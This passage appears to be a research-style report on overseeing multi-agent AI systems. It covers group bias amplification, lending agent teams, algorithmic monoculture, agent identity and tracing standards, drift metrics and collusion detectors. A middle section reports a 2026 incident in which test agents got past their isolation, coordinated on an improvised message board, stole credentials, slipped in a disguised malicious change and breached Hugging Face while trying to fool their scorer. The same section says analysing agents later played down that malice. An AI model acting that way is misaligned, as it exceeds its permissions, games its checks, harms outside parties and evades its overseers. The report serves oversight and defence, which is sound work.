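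Each group still settled on a single name. Groups chose some names much more often than chance would explain, even when agents with no history had chosen between those names evenly. A supervisor who tested one agent with no history would have found no preference, and the bias appeared only in the results of many groups.

If agents treated all names alike at every stage, no name could win more often than another over many runs. So when their first choices are even but the final results are not, the agents must respond differently to some names once they have a history. A more thorough test of a single agent could look for this bias by giving it invented histories.

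A tiny lean in each agent can strongly affect what a group settles on. Suppose half of a group of 24 agents use name A and half use name B. Whenever two agents with different names meet, one of them switches, and they settle on B 55% of the time. In this simplified game, the whole group ends up using B 92% of the time. If the lean is only 51%, that happens 62% of the time in a group of 24 and 98% of the time in a group of 200. A tester would need nearly 10,000 trials to measure one agent's lean to within one percentage point, and might well dismiss a result of 51% as harmless, because a test of one agent doesn't show how the effect grows with the size of the group.

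Critics also argued that the models might be repeating a known result from their training data, since the naming game is a standard experiment in social science. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They accept that training data can distort such experiments but argue that real group dynamics can still occur, and that these differ from model to model. A supervisor would have to deal with a group bias whatever its origin, so the dispute matters most for judging whether the effect would carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

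Choosing names is also very different from most work that firms give to agents. The experiment shows that a group can amplify a bias too small for an ordinary test to detect, but it does not estimate how often this happens in businesses.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some agents found ways around both limits. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of them broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

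Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model that OpenAI used only internally.

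Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve by the permitted method. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) notes that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

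A supervisor reading a single agent's transcript would often have seen enough to raise the alarm. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. This differs from the courier's refusal, where every step looked prudent.

The joint record showed that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. Someone who saw only the end of such a run could easily have mistaken it for an ordinary failure.

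Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. They add that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period, and that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped.

People at OpenAI noticed parts of this well before the attack:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
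- **27 June:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** While dealing with an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. The leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the communication between agents was.
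- **7 and 8 July:** Cybersecurity tests resumed, and a day later agents set up a new board.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach.
- **19 and 20 July:** A new alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, and it found evidence linking its own agents to the breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

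Ordinary controls would therefore have prevented much of what happened. Proper isolation would have kept the agents apart and off the internet. OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI was judging its own product with hindsight, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had responded better than they did to the one in June. They already knew about a message board by then, but they let the run continue.

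It is hard to say how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without contact with each other. Most were copies of one model, and many faced the same kind of impossible task, so some might have reached the same idea separately. But the timing suggests that contact mattered a great deal. Hundreds of agents dropped other work and turned to Hugging Face after one of them posted a working method. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. Rerunning the tasks with the channel closed would test the effect of contact more directly.

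The investigation had a similar problem. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the analysing agent's account did not make clear that the change was malicious.

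## Lending: when separately tested models decide together

Researchers have also built teams of language models that assess loan applicants, and some have compared a team's decisions with those of its members. This work is closer than petrol stations or naming games to the case of the bank whose four agents refused the courier.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, says in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that banks are moving quickly to use AI in credit risk and document processing, but more cautiously in core financial decisions.

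### A credit team made of language models

Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *MASCA*, describe a system that divides a loan decision among nine agents, much as a bank's credit department divides it among staff:

1. Three agents prepare the data. One checks and formats it, one writes a profile of the applicant, and one calculates figures such as the ratio of debt to income.
2. Four agents assess the applicant side by side. Three look for risks in the credit history, the income and the debts, and the fourth sets out the reasons to lend.
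3. A reviewing agent weighs the risks against the rewards and tries out different scenarios.
4. A final agent combines all this and approves or refuses the loan.

The four assessments all start from the same prepared data, so they are less independent than they look. If the first agents drop two of the courier's deposits, all four assessments will use an income that is too low, and their agreement won't show that the income is right. Jajoo and colleagues argue that later agents correct earlier ones, and a version with all the agents on one level did score worse than the layered version. But a later agent can correct only what it can see, and a tidy profile may give no sign that deposits are missing.

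In a test on 200 applicants from a public German dataset, the best version of MASCA combined two OpenAI models and classified 60% correctly. When a single model did all the work, accuracy was at most 45.5%. Both results are worse than a bank would have achieved by approving everyone. The published figures imply that 132 of the 200 applicants were good credit risks, so that bank would have been right 66% of the time. MASCA approved 168 applicants, of whom 110 were good risks, about the same share as a random choice would have produced.

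Jajoo and colleagues also tested the whole system for gender bias. In 115 applications, they changed the applicant's gender from male to female and nothing else. Fourteen outcomes changed, and accuracy fell from 65% to 58%. When they removed gender altogether, accuracy fell further, to 51%. They suspect other details in the file correlate with gender. But the agents may also react to any change in wording, or give different answers to identical applications. Running the original applications twice would show how many of the fourteen changes could be due to chance.

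### Debates between three models

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, compared the bias of teams with the bias of their members. The researchers, most of whom work for Visa, formed 20 three-model teams from ten language models made by five companies. Twelve teams judged whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The other eight judged whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk.

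The models debated each case in one of two formats. In the Memory format, each model saw what the others had answered so far and suggested improvements. In Collective Refinement, each model drafted an answer alone, then revised it after reading the other drafts. A debate ended when all the models agreed or after five rounds.

One of the study's measures is the accuracy gap, the difference between the share of correct answers for men and the share for women. Three of the teams that estimated incomes had these gaps:

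| Team | Each model alone | Team, Memory | Team, Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

Suppose a bank's model validator, the person who tests models before the bank uses them, allows an accuracy gap of at most 0.12. All three models in the first team would pass, but the team would fail in both formats. In the third team, Grok 4 would fail, although the team would pass.

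A team of models can be more biased than its members even if they never exchange information about a case. Suppose three models each judge 80% of men and 80% of women correctly, and the majority decides. If the models' mistakes about men are independent, the majority is right about 89.6% of men. If all three make their mistakes about the same women, the majority is right about only 80% of women. The team is then almost ten percentage points more accurate for men than for women, although each model is equally accurate for both. As with the lender's two stages, the result depends on how much the errors overlap.

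Most teams in the study did not make bias worse. Compared with a member working alone, the median accuracy gap was about 3% smaller in the income task and 8% smaller in the credit task. But the gap in precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) had median increases of 6% and 10%. A few increases were far larger, up to about tenfold.

The tenfold increase seems to come from dividing by a very small number. In the income task, Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 0.023, and its team with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 0.256 in the Memory format, about eleven times as large. But Claude Sonnet 4 alone had a gap of 0.277, larger than the team's, so a validator who tested all three models would have had a warning.

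The credit task contains a more worrying example. Although the headline result was that no team had a larger accuracy gap than its worst member in either format, one team had a larger gap in false positive rates than any of its members. False positives here are reliable customers labelled high-risk. When GPT-4o, Mistral Nemo and GPT-4.1 Nano worked alone, their false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.024 to 0.038. After they debated in the Memory format, the difference was 0.076, twice that of the worst member. With Collective Refinement it was 0.037.

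Such differences may depend on very few people. If about a third of the 488 people in the income task were women, as in the full dataset, three or four more correct answers about women would raise a gap from 0.115 to 0.136. Madigan and colleagues report no margins of error, and with 20 teams, two formats and six measures, chance alone would produce some large changes. The summary of the German results also doesn't match the detailed figures. It puts the 95th percentile at an increase of 170%, but no precision gap in the detailed figures grew by more than about half.

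The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because models working alone were told not to give any reasoning, while models in a debate had to explain their answers. Writing out reasons might change a model's decisions even without other models. A fairer baseline would have three models each explain an answer, then vote without discussion.

Both datasets date from the 1990s or earlier, and researchers have used them so often that the models may have seen them in training. The study also told the agents each person's gender, which a lender bound by fair-lending law would usually keep out of a credit model. Madigan and colleagues have good grounds for asking banks to test a team of agents as a unit, but because of these limitations, their figures cannot show how often a bank's team would be more biased than its members.

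### Applicants with thin credit files

The courier lost the loan because several agents made deductions for uncertainty. The counterexample in ARIA, the architecture proposed by researchers at Santander, also depends on such deductions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues consider applicants with thin files, meaning short or sparse credit records. These applicants are as creditworthy on average as those with long records, but a lender's estimates for them are less certain. Each scoring component lowers its estimate to allow for this:

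score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

In the simulation, average creditworthiness is 0.5 in both groups. The uncertainty is 0.30 for applicants with long records and 0.65 for those with thin files, and caution starts at about 0.3. An average applicant with a long record therefore scores 0.41, and an average applicant with a thin file scores 0.305. If the pass mark were 0.35, only the applicant with the long record would get a loan.

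The local check tests whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision. They always do, so every component passes, even though people who are equally likely to repay get different results.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such components over 400 steps and repeated the run 20 times. The gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 0.05 to 0.41, though no component failed its local check. In another version, a monitor measured the gap across the whole population, and whenever it exceeded 0.05, the system cut the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction in proportion to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

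An ordinary disparity test on each component would also have found the problem, because every component subtracts more from applicants with thin files, so its own approval rates differ between the groups. Lenders have experience with such tests, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) calls their testing programmes the longest-running algorithmic fairness programmes. The simulation therefore shows that one kind of local check, a consistency test, is too weak. The lender with two stages is a better argument for monitoring the whole system, because each of its stages also passes a disparity test.

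The simulation was also set up so that the gap would grow. The components are meant to become more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses on loans. But in the published settings, each component's caution changes by a random amount averaging about 0.012 per step. After 100 steps, caution would be about 1.5, and the difference between the two average applicants' scores would have grown from 0.105 to 0.525. The 0.41 figure therefore reflects the chosen settings, and de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues do not offer it as an estimate for real banks.

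The figure of 0.052 depends just as much on the set-up. The simulated monitor measures the gap directly, and the correction acts on the cause. A bank may not know which group each applicant belongs to, and it would notice changes only after a delay. The simulation also leaves out what the correction would cost the bank or its customers.

Monitoring the whole population would still reveal gaps that testing each component can miss. If approval rates are near 50% and a component has seen 100 people from each group, chance alone typically produces a difference of about seven percentage points, enough to hide a real gap of five. Pooling the decisions of 200 such components reduces the difference due to chance to about half a point.

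Deductions also add up when agents work in sequence, as they did for the courier. If three agents in a row each make the deduction above, the average applicant with a thin file loses 0.585 and the average applicant with a long record loses 0.27. The gap between them is three times the gap that one agent causes, even though each agent's deduction could be within a limit set for individual agents.

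### When many lenders use similar models

Even a lender that tests its whole process sees only its own applicants. Suppose five lenders each refuse 20% of the people who apply, and everyone applies to all five. If the lenders' decisions are independent, all five refuse only 32 in every 100,000 applicants. If the lenders use the same model on the same data, they refuse the same people, and 20,000 cannot get a loan anywhere. If three lenders buy from one vendor and two from another, and the two vendors' models make independent decisions, the number is 4,000. Each lender refuses 20% in all these cases, so it could not detect the difference from its own figures.

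Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that all grow one crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) summarises work by Bommasani and colleagues on outcome homogenisation, a possible result in which the same people repeatedly suffer errors or refusals. It also cites Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting people out on this scale is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

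Monoculture can also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can happen without an unexpected shock, such as a recession that the algorithm handles badly, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each user separately.

When lenders use different models, good borrowers are less likely to be rejected everywhere, but bad borrowers are more likely to be approved somewhere. Suppose five lenders each have their own model, which misjudges 10% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones, and the models' mistakes are independent. Suppose also that a single model shared by all five would misjudge only 8% of each group. With the shared model, 8% of good borrowers cannot get a loan anywhere, while with separate models this happens to only one in 100,000. But separate models also give bad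 borrowers five chances, so 41% of them can get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 8% under the shared model. Defaults on those loans would hurt the lenders and some of the borrowers.

The best field evidence on monoculture comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million job applications from 3 million people, all screened by models from one vendor, pymetrics. Some employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was guaranteed to be rejected by the others. But some applicants were rejected everywhere even when different pymetrics models had assessed them.

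Bommasani and colleagues found that the share of people rejected everywhere fell with each additional application, but more slowly than it would if decisions were independent. To bring that share below 0.1%, applicants would need to send 25 applications instead of 10. Their simulation suggests that every applicant would have been recommended by at least one pymetrics model, and that those rejected everywhere had not applied to an employer whose model favoured them.

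Buying from different vendors may not make decisions independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulated job market in which firms use language models to rank applicants and each firm interviews the top quarter. If ten firms instead ranked applicants at random, 5.6% of applicants would get no interview. Somewhat more applicants got no interview when all firms used models from one company, or all used the latest models, than when each firm picked a model at random. This measure does not account for whether applicants suited the jobs, so some exclusions may have been correct.

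A count of the models in use can also overstate how varied the decisions are. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) simulated markets of 15 borrower agents, with five running on each of three small language models. In every round, a borrower could borrow to buy more of an asset, sell some of it to repay debt, or do nothing. One model accounted for 86% of the purchases on credit, and another never traded.

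Li also varied the order in which the menu listed these options. In some markets all borrowers saw the same order, and in matched markets the orders were mixed. All four markets where everyone saw borrowing first ended with more debt than their matched markets, and all four where everyone saw repayment first ended with less. Markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than those that listed repayment first. A shared menu can therefore push different agents in the same direction. The experiment tested small models acting as borrowers, so it doesn't show whether the order of "approve" and "refuse" would affect lenders' agents in the same way.

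*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the case against monoculture in hiring by looking at who ultimately gets the jobs. Replacing a shared algorithm might only shift the exclusion to other people, since a job that one candidate loses can go to another. This defence of monoculture is weaker in lending, because refusing one applicant does not by itself give someone else a loan.

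Some of the conditions for a monoculture exist in lending. The Financial Stability Board reports that some banks use credit-scoring models from outside suppliers, and that smaller institutions in some countries develop scoring tools with AI providers. But nobody seems to have published a count of the people every lender refuses, comparable to the one for hiring.

### What to measure beyond each model

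A model validator usually tests one model on a set of cases chosen for that model. Someone who supervises the whole lending process has to start with everyone who applied and count how many in each group received a loan. The applicants include people whom a fraud screen stopped before the credit model scored them, and people who gave up because an agent kept requesting more documents.

Equal approval rates can hide unequal treatment during the decision process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied hiring committees made up of language models. The committees received versions of the same CV that differed only in details such as a career gap or the applicant's university. Hiring rates were fairly balanced, but the agents expressed more suspicion about applicants with career gaps and were more likely to favour investigating them sceptically.

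Zhao and colleagues then added instructions to correct such behaviour. These reduced their combined measure of unfairness by 72% and changed the hiring rate by less than two percentage points. The unfairness measure relies partly on keyword searches, and nobody carried out the investigations, so the effect on real applicants is unknown. A lender could measure the burden more directly by counting document requests and days of waiting for each group.

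As with the fraud screen, changing one part of the system requires measuring the whole system again. GPT-4.1 belonged to all three income-estimating teams in the table above. Its own accuracy gap was 0.109, but its teams' gaps ranged from 0.077 to 0.136, depending on the other members and the debate format.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large American online lending platform by comparing returns on loans to different groups, because approval rates alone don't show whether a lender judged people's risk correctly. If lenders compete and are indifferent to risk, every loan should earn the same expected return, so higher returns on loans to one group suggest that the lender charged that group too much. But lenders may want a premium for riskier loans, so a difference in returns needs further investigation.

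Returns also give no information about people who never got a loan. If every lender refuses applicants with little credit history, those applicants cannot build a record, and no lender finds out which of them would have repaid. A lender can learn more by approving a small random share of applicants just below its pass mark and accepting the losses as the cost of the test.

That test would also help estimate the most important figure for the market as a whole, the share of people who would have repaid a loan but whom every lender refused. Some applicants can't afford a loan, and all competent lenders should refuse them. Separating the two groups would require matching applications across lenders, because each lender can count its own refusals but can't see whether those people found a loan elsewhere.

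## Recording and monitoring what passes between agents

A lender can count the refusals in each group from applications and decisions alone. To find out which agents produced a gap between groups, or to notice a problem before it affects the totals, the lender also needs a record of what the agents passed to one another.

In a 2026 article in *AI & Society*, Bohr proposes "coordination transparency", which means observing and steering the interactions between agents as they happen instead of explaining single outputs afterwards. Its four components are interaction logging, live coordination monitoring, intervention hooks and boundary conditions. The bank with four agents might log every hand-off, monitor how much each agent deducts from an applicant's income, add points where a person can hold an application, and limit the total deduction. That limit could have caught the courier's refusal,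 in which three prudent deductions added up.

Bohr argues on theoretical grounds that tools designed for human decision-making create "governance illusions" when machines coordinate, because the interface makes it look as if someone is in control when nobody is. Live monitoring helps only if someone knows which pattern to look for. Margins at the German petrol stations took about a year to start rising, so a live view of one day's prices might have shown nothing odd.

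Builders of systems with several language-model agents have not settled on what to make visible. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) studied early adopters who build such systems and describe transparency in them as under-defined. At a minimum, a supervisor needs to know who acted and for whom, what each agent passed on, which agents depend on which, and what the agents did collectively.

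### Who acted, and on whose authority

If a bank's four agents share one account on the document server, the server's log cannot show which of them opened a payslip. Each agent therefore needs its own identity. ARIA, an architecture from researchers at Santander, includes a registry that lists every agent's identity, version, owner, purpose, underlying model and where it is used. Its authority matrix sets out what each agent may do in each workflow, with which tools and data, and in which jurisdiction.

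Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), consider how far existing standards could support this. Their main candidates would do the following jobs for a lender:

| Standard | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Tokens that grant access to particular resources | The income agent receives a token for one applicant's bank statements |
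| OpenID Connect | Identity information, built on OAuth | The statement service checks which loan officer signed in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Cryptographic identities for running software | The income agent proves that it is the bank's own program |
| SCIM | A way to create, update and revoke identities across systems | The bank retires an agent, and every system removes its account |
| NGAC | Detailed access rules that can change after an event | Closing an application ends the agents' access to its files |
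| Model Context Protocol | A common way for agents to find and use tools and data | The credit agent calls a scoring model, with OAuth controlling access |

Delegation is the harder problem. A loan officer who may open any file in her branch asks a coordinating agent to assess the courier, and that agent asks the income agent for an estimate. If the income agent inherits the officer's full access, an instruction hidden in a payslip could make it open other customers' files. It is safer to narrow access at each step, so that the coordinating agent can open only the courier's file and the income agent can read only a year of statements.

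A delegation record could list who gave the authority, who received it, the task, the permitted actions and the expiry time, and link to the previous delegation. A supervisor could then trace any access back to the officer's request. Agents also have to check their authority when they act. The purchasing agent that spent more than its new limit had checked only at the start of the negotiation.

Booth and colleagues list delegation "on behalf of" someone else among their open questions. They also ask how to give an agent the least authority it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, whether its identity should be permanent or last for only one task, and how to treat data it combines from several sources. An officer might have permission to see each source but not the combined profile.

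They also ask how to make logs tamper-proof and how to ensure non-repudiation, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action or the human authorisation behind it. Cryptography can partly help by including in each log entry a short fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints without being detected, unless an outsider holds a recent copy.

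A log entry can be false even if nobody has altered it. Agents that write their own logs can omit or misdescribe what they did, so the tool or payment system should keep a separate record. Stolen credentials also lead to false entries, because the system records the action under the wrong actor's name. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials they had stolen.

The NIST project concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and initially excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so an applicant's personal agent would probably fall outside it. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, as one of its co-authors, Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre that runs the project, offers a summary of the comments but no practice guide yet. ("SI"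 stands for "super intelligence", the page's current term for AI.)

### Following one application through several agents

Identity records show which agents handled the courier's application, but not how one agent's output became another's input. Software engineers use tracing to record that connection. Each operation produces a span, a timed record with its own number and the number of the operation that started it. All the spans from one case share a trace number. An investigator could look up the courier's trace and see, in order, the document agent reading the statements, the income agent making its estimate and the credit agent refusing the loan.

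OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for such records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires the record of each call to an agent to include the type of operation and the model provider. The record should also identify the agent, its version, the model, the conversation and the data source, where that information is available. The project's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* adds conventions for the Model Context Protocol, through which agents use tools.

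The required and recommended fields for calling an agent do not include the person or firm the agent acts for, or the authority it holds. A bank could add its own fields, but the data company that supplies its income estimates might use different ones. A trace could therefore show that an agent opened a file without showing whether it had permission.

The conventions also leave out instructions and messages unless a developer chooses to include them. Without the messages, the courier's trace would show that the income agent sent something to the credit agent, but not that it had written "treat with caution". Including everything would fill the log with payslips and private correspondence. The bank could instead record a few important facts in fixed fields, such as whether an estimate already includes a deduction for uncertainty.

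These conventions are still in development. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a blog post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also tells developers of existing tools not to switch to the newer version by default. Two agents in the same bank may therefore record the same fact under different names, and someone has to match the names before comparing the records.

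Traces work best when one agent calls another directly and passes on the trace number. The link disappears if one agent writes to a shared file and another reads it a week later. To keep the link, both agents' records must include the file's identifier and version. In the earlier example of the forged email, these records would connect the change to a supplier's bank details with the payment that followed.

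Tracing also covers only the channels developers know about. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, so it had no reason to build tracing for the message boards they improvised. Records from the network and storage systems can reveal traffic missing from the traces, provided the agents cannot alter those records too.

### Building the dependency graph

A trace follows one application, while a dependency graph combines many traces with what the bank knows about how it built its agents. ARIA's graph records delegation, messages, shared resources and common feedback signals. Agents can affect one another through common feedback signals without any contact, as the petrol stations did through their public prices.

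A bank could draw the graph twice, once from its registry and authority matrix to show which links it permits, and once from traces to show which links the agents use. If a link appears only in the traces, an agent may have found a channel that nobody approved. If a permitted link never appears in the traces, the bank can consider withdrawing that authority.

The graph also helps trace an error forward. If the data company discovers a fault in its income model, the links from that model lead to the dozen lenders that use it. The same graph can show that five apparently separate checks all depend on one model.

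Such a search has to follow the order of events. If agent B wrote to agent C at nine and first heard from agent A at ten, nothing A told B can explain what B wrote to C, but a graph without timestamps would still show a path from A to C. The search also has to account for model versions, because the credit agent that refused the courier in March may have been running on a different model by June.

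Large populations of agents have many possible links. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack could form 719,400 pairs. Treating the board as a node reduces this to 1,200 links, one for each agent, but the graph no longer shows who replied to whom. A supervisor might start with the smaller graph and look up the messages only where something seems wrong.

The graph needs a way to mark permissions that are dangerous only in combination, such as those in the supplier example. Even then, a link shows only that influence is possible. The bank would have to rerun a customer's income estimate without the note about her illness to find out whether the note lowered it.

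### Measuring drift across the whole population

Every link in the graph may be permitted while the agents' combined decisions move away from what the bank expects. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a statistic called M2 to measure such a change:

M2 = 1 − JS(observed, expected) / log 2

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of shares differ. M2 equals 1 when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and 0 when the two sets have no category in common.

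A bank might expect its agents to approve 50% of applications, refer 30% to a person and refuse 20%. In one week they approve 30%, refer 30% and refuse 40%. The first step is to find the midpoint between expectation and observation for each decision:

| Decision | Expected | Observed | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Refer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refuse | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

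The next step compares each column with the midpoint, by multiplying every share by the natural logarithm of that share divided by the midpoint and adding up the results:

- **Expected:** 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.0305
- **Observed:** 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0288

The divergence is the average of these two figures, about 0.0296. Dividing it by log 2 (about 0.693) gives 0.043, so M2 is about 0.957.

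Refusals have doubled, even though an M2 of 0.957 sounds close to perfect. M2 is not a percentage of correct decisions, and a bank has to work out how much it normally varies. If the week's figures came from 400 decisions and nothing had changed, chance would push M2 below about 0.997 only one week in 20, so 0.957 would be very strong evidence of a change. If they came from 20 decisions, 0.957 could easily be chance. M2 also doesn't show whether a change is harmful, because a welcome change in the pattern of decisions would lower it too.

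De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that M2 can miss harms that leave the monitored totals unchanged. For example, a bank has 500 applicants in each of two groups and normally refuses 100 in each. Later it refuses 40 in group A and 160 in group B. Total refusals and approvals are the same as before, so M2 stays at exactly 1, although people in group B are now four times as likely to be refused as people in group A.

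Counting each group's decisions separately would lower M2 to about 0.98 in this example. But the bank would need to know each applicant's group, and harm could still move between smaller groups within A or B. For a known concern such as group B's refusals, comparing 8% with 32% is easier to understand than either value of M2.

Separate monitors for each stage have the same weakness. In the earlier example of the fraud screen and the credit model, a change in the overlap between their refusals could cut the share of applicants who get loans by 20 percentage points without affecting either stage's figures, so only a monitor that counts final outcomes would detect it.

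The expected shares can also be wrong. If a bank takes them from past decisions that were unfair to group B, M2 will be high as long as the unfairness continues. If the bank keeps updating them with recent decisions, it may accept a slow drift as normal. ARIA therefore keeps the expected shares fixed during each evaluation period and saves the old version for auditors whenever someone updates them.

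### How much earlier M2 raised the alarm

In a simulation, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues compared M2 with a simpler monitor that counted only prohibited actions. The agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and both monitors saw 400 decisions at each step. The researchers defined a violation as prohibited actions exceeding 10% of the total. M2 raised the alarm a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for the simpler monitor.

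This advantage came largely from how De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues set up the drift. For the first 70 steps, only the shares of the seven harmless kinds of action changed, a shift that M2 could detect and the simpler monitor could not. Prohibited actions began to increase only after that. If real agents' drift began with prohibited actions, this early warning would disappear. They therefore claim only that M2 can give earlier warning when drift first appears among harmless actions.

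They have not yet compared M2 with other general tests for drift, such as the population stability index, a common check in credit scoring. The index multiplies each change in share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then sums the results. It is about 0.24 for the bank's shares above. A bank that already calculates this index would need evidence that M2 detects drift earlier or more reliably.

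Both monitors gave false alarms in at most 5% of the simulated runs without drift. Half of all runs contained drift, which is probably far more than a bank would see. If one monitoring period in 100 contained drift and the monitor always caught it, a 5% false alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in six was genuine. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but less so if it automatically stops a lending process.

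### Looking for unusual links and hidden cooperation

M2 tracks totals, while other monitors track the agents and links behind them. ARIA suggests comparing each agent's decisions with its usual pattern, checking whether agents treat similar cases consistently, and tracking changes in the dependency graph. It also includes a monitor for agents that repeatedly approach the edge of their authority. For example, if a payments agent with a $500 limit suddenly makes many payments of $499, someone should find out why, even though the agent has broken no rule.

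A graph-based anomaly detector first learns what is normal. A simple version counts how many other agents each agent contacts, how often, and how many of those contacts are new. It then flags large departures from the agent's own history or from similar agents. A more elaborate version trains a neural network to summarise each agent's neighbourhood in the graph and predict its links, then flags links to which the network assigns a very low probability.

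The agent that sent hundreds of assignments on OpenAI's message board would probably have stood out in such a graph. But an agent that coordinates others also sends many assignments, so the detector has to account for each agent's role. Gradual changes are harder to catch, especially if the detector keeps learning from recent data. If all the agents change together, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change.

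The number of false alarms also depends on whether a detector checks individual agents or pairs of agents. With 1,200 agents, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of what it checks raises about one false alarm per round if it checks each agent, and about 719 if it checks every possible pair.

A collusion detector looks for agents that cooperate when they should act independently. It can test whether their actions are more closely related than their circumstances explain. A common measure of this relationship is mutual information, or how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's.

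Agents can act alike for innocent reasons. For example, two sellers might each choose a high or low price every day, with wholesale costs high on half the days. Each seller independently charges the high price 95% of the time when costs are high and 5% of the time when they are low. Their prices match on about 90% of days, and the mutual information between the prices is about 0.55 bits out of a possible 1. If the detector compares only days with the same costs, the mutual information falls to zero. But comparing days this way can also hide real collusion, such as when the sellers use cost announcements as a cue to raise prices together.

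Three agents can also coordinate even when every pair of them looks independent. Suppose agents A and B each choose yes or no at random, and agent C chooses yes if their answers differ and no if they match. Neither A's answer nor B's alone helps predict C's, but the two together determine it. A detector would have to examine all three agents at once, and 1,200 agents form about 287 million groups of three.

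Some detectors examine the messages or the models' internal calculations as well as the agents' actions. A bank that rents its models may have no access to those calculations. In *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it wants to fund work on collusion detection. It wants methods that work when a supervisor sees only some of the interactions and messages, preferably while protecting privacy. This partial view is closer to what a bank or regulator would have than the full view researchers can have in an experiment.

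### Finding the responsible agent and step

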